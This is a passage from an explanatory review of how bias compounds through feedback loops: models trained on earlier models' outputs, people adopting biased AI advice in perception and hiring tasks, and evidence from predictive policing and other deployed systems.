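In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested harsher conditions by training chains of up to 40 models, each partly or wholly on its predecessor's outputs. In some chains, an image generator supplied the pictures and each classifier labelled them for the next. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations, and differences between the colour groups grew. On FairFace, a set of face pictures, accuracy started at 57% and was no better than chance within 10 generations.

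In other chains, each generator also learned from pictures made by the one before. Rare kinds of picture disappeared first, a process called model collapse. On CelebA, the celebrity photographs, the minority group's share of generated faces fell to 0%. The generated pictures became useless for training a classifier after about 15 generations for one digit set and within five for CelebA and FairFace.

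Wyllie and colleagues found that replacing all the real data with model outputs at every step reduced accuracy and fairness, even when the original data was unbiased. Developers would have little reason to discard all their real data, and the decline was much slower when half of each training set was real.

Each classifier in the labelling chains appeared nearly 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair when the researchers tested it against its predecessor's labels. A developer who unknowingly audits a model with machine-made labels could therefore miss the decline entirely. Keeping a human-labelled test set from before the loop began would avoid this.

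As a remedy, the researchers selected training batches with equal quotas for every combination of group and label, as far as the available pictures allowed. This reduced unfairness on the digits and on CelebA. It did not help in the FairFace labelling chain, because the generator produced too few acceptable non-white faces. Balancing generated data can't restore people the generator no longer depicts, so this remedy has to start early or draw on new data.

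*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes language models that were repeatedly trained on synthetic biographies based on Bias in Bios, a dataset of people's occupations. Differences between demographic groups grew well before the usual signs of model collapse appeared, even while the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, was falling. The effect was strongest when models were repeatedly trained on their own outputs. Developers who monitor only general language quality could therefore miss growing bias. But this controlled experiment doesn't establish that the mixture of human and machine text on the web has the same effect.

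### People who learn from a biased system

A model can also affect later data by changing the judgements of people who never copy its answers. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

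A neural network trained on people's answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets. Noise in those answers seems to have caused this. When the researchers trained the network on correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", its answers had the same 3-point tilt. When they used random labels with that tilt, it answered "sad" every time, as a model would if it had no useful evidence and had to choose.

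The researchers then showed the network's answers to 50 new people, who gave their own answer on each trial before seeing the network's. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% beforehand to 56.3% on average, and to 61.4% in the last block of trials. Because they answered first, they had learned the bias rather than copying individual answers. Another 50 people, who saw answers from humans instead of the network's, showed no clear change.

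Part of the difference came from what participants believed about the source of the answers. When they thought the network's answers came from a person, their own "more sad" answers rose only to 55.3% in the last block.

The same study tested whether images from Stable Diffusion influence people's judgments. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants repeatedly chose, from six faces of different races and sexes, the person most likely to be a financial manager. After they saw the generated pictures, the share of their choices that were white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

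The influence can also be beneficial. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm reduced their own average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long any of these changes last. They also didn't complete the loop by training a second network on the answers of people who had learned from the first.

The same concern applies to hiring, where decisions have larger consequences. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from an AI system. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes the candidates for each job as two white men, two Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and one unqualified person. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, people chose white and non-white candidates equally often. With moderately biased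 advice, they favoured whichever group the advice favoured. With severely biased advice, they chose the favoured candidates about 90% of the time, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

Wilson and colleagues found that people could be swayed even if they thought the recommendations were poor. This is a problem for employers who expect human review to catch bias. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. If reviewers adopt the tool's preferences, their decisions enter the records as human judgements, and a later model may learn from them.

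Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that this creates a feedback loop in which bias compounds with each generation of models. Their conclusion goes further than the experiments. Wilson and colleagues measured how AI advice affected people, but didn't train a new model on the resulting choices or follow real employers over time. A representative dataset could help if it made the advice fairer, but it would not prevent the loop if the advice were biased for another reason, such as a faulty label.

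### Evidence from systems in use

There is some evidence that models' outputs get back into their data. Lum and Isaac describe Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from web searches and predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people attribute the error to Google's own search suggestions, which had begun offering flu-related searches to people who weren't ill. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers started watermarking machine translations because they worried about training on them. Neither case involved measuring bias between groups.

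Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler tested predictive policing more directly. Their randomised trial, reported in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between predictive and ordinary patrols. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the PredPol algorithm, though randomisation makes it harder for a researcher's expectations to affect such a result. The trial is evidence against a large immediate effect on who gets arrested, but weaker evidence against a feedback loop, which may take years to develop. If the ordinary patrols also follow past crime records, both kinds of patrol may repeat the same bias.

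To detect a feedback loop in policing, researchers would need several years of patrol logs and crime records from cities that adopted the software at different times. They would also need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a victim survey. A department could send a small share of patrols to randomly chosen districts and compare the crime they recorded with the software's predictions. If the gap between predicted and surveyed crime kept growing only where the software directed patrols, that would be good evidence of a loop.

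Companies already have error rates, cancellations and retraining dates, which are much of what researchers need to study whether bias grows when users leave. They would also have to ask some users, with consent, about their language or accent. Randomly giving users a better or worse version of the model could show whether errors cause people to leave, and comparing successive training sets would show whether the share of data from speakers of that language or accent then fell.

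The spread of machine-made examples is harder to measure because most text and pictures carry no reliable record of their origin. A developer could keep such a record for its own data, then train two otherwise identical models, one with the machine-made examples and one without. Repeating the comparison at each update would show whether those examples add bias under realistic conditions.

In hiring, an employer could withhold the AI's advice from reviewers for a random sample of applications and compare their choices with those they made after seeing the advice. To complete the test, the developer would have to train one new model on each set of choices and check whether the model trained on the advised choices was more biased.
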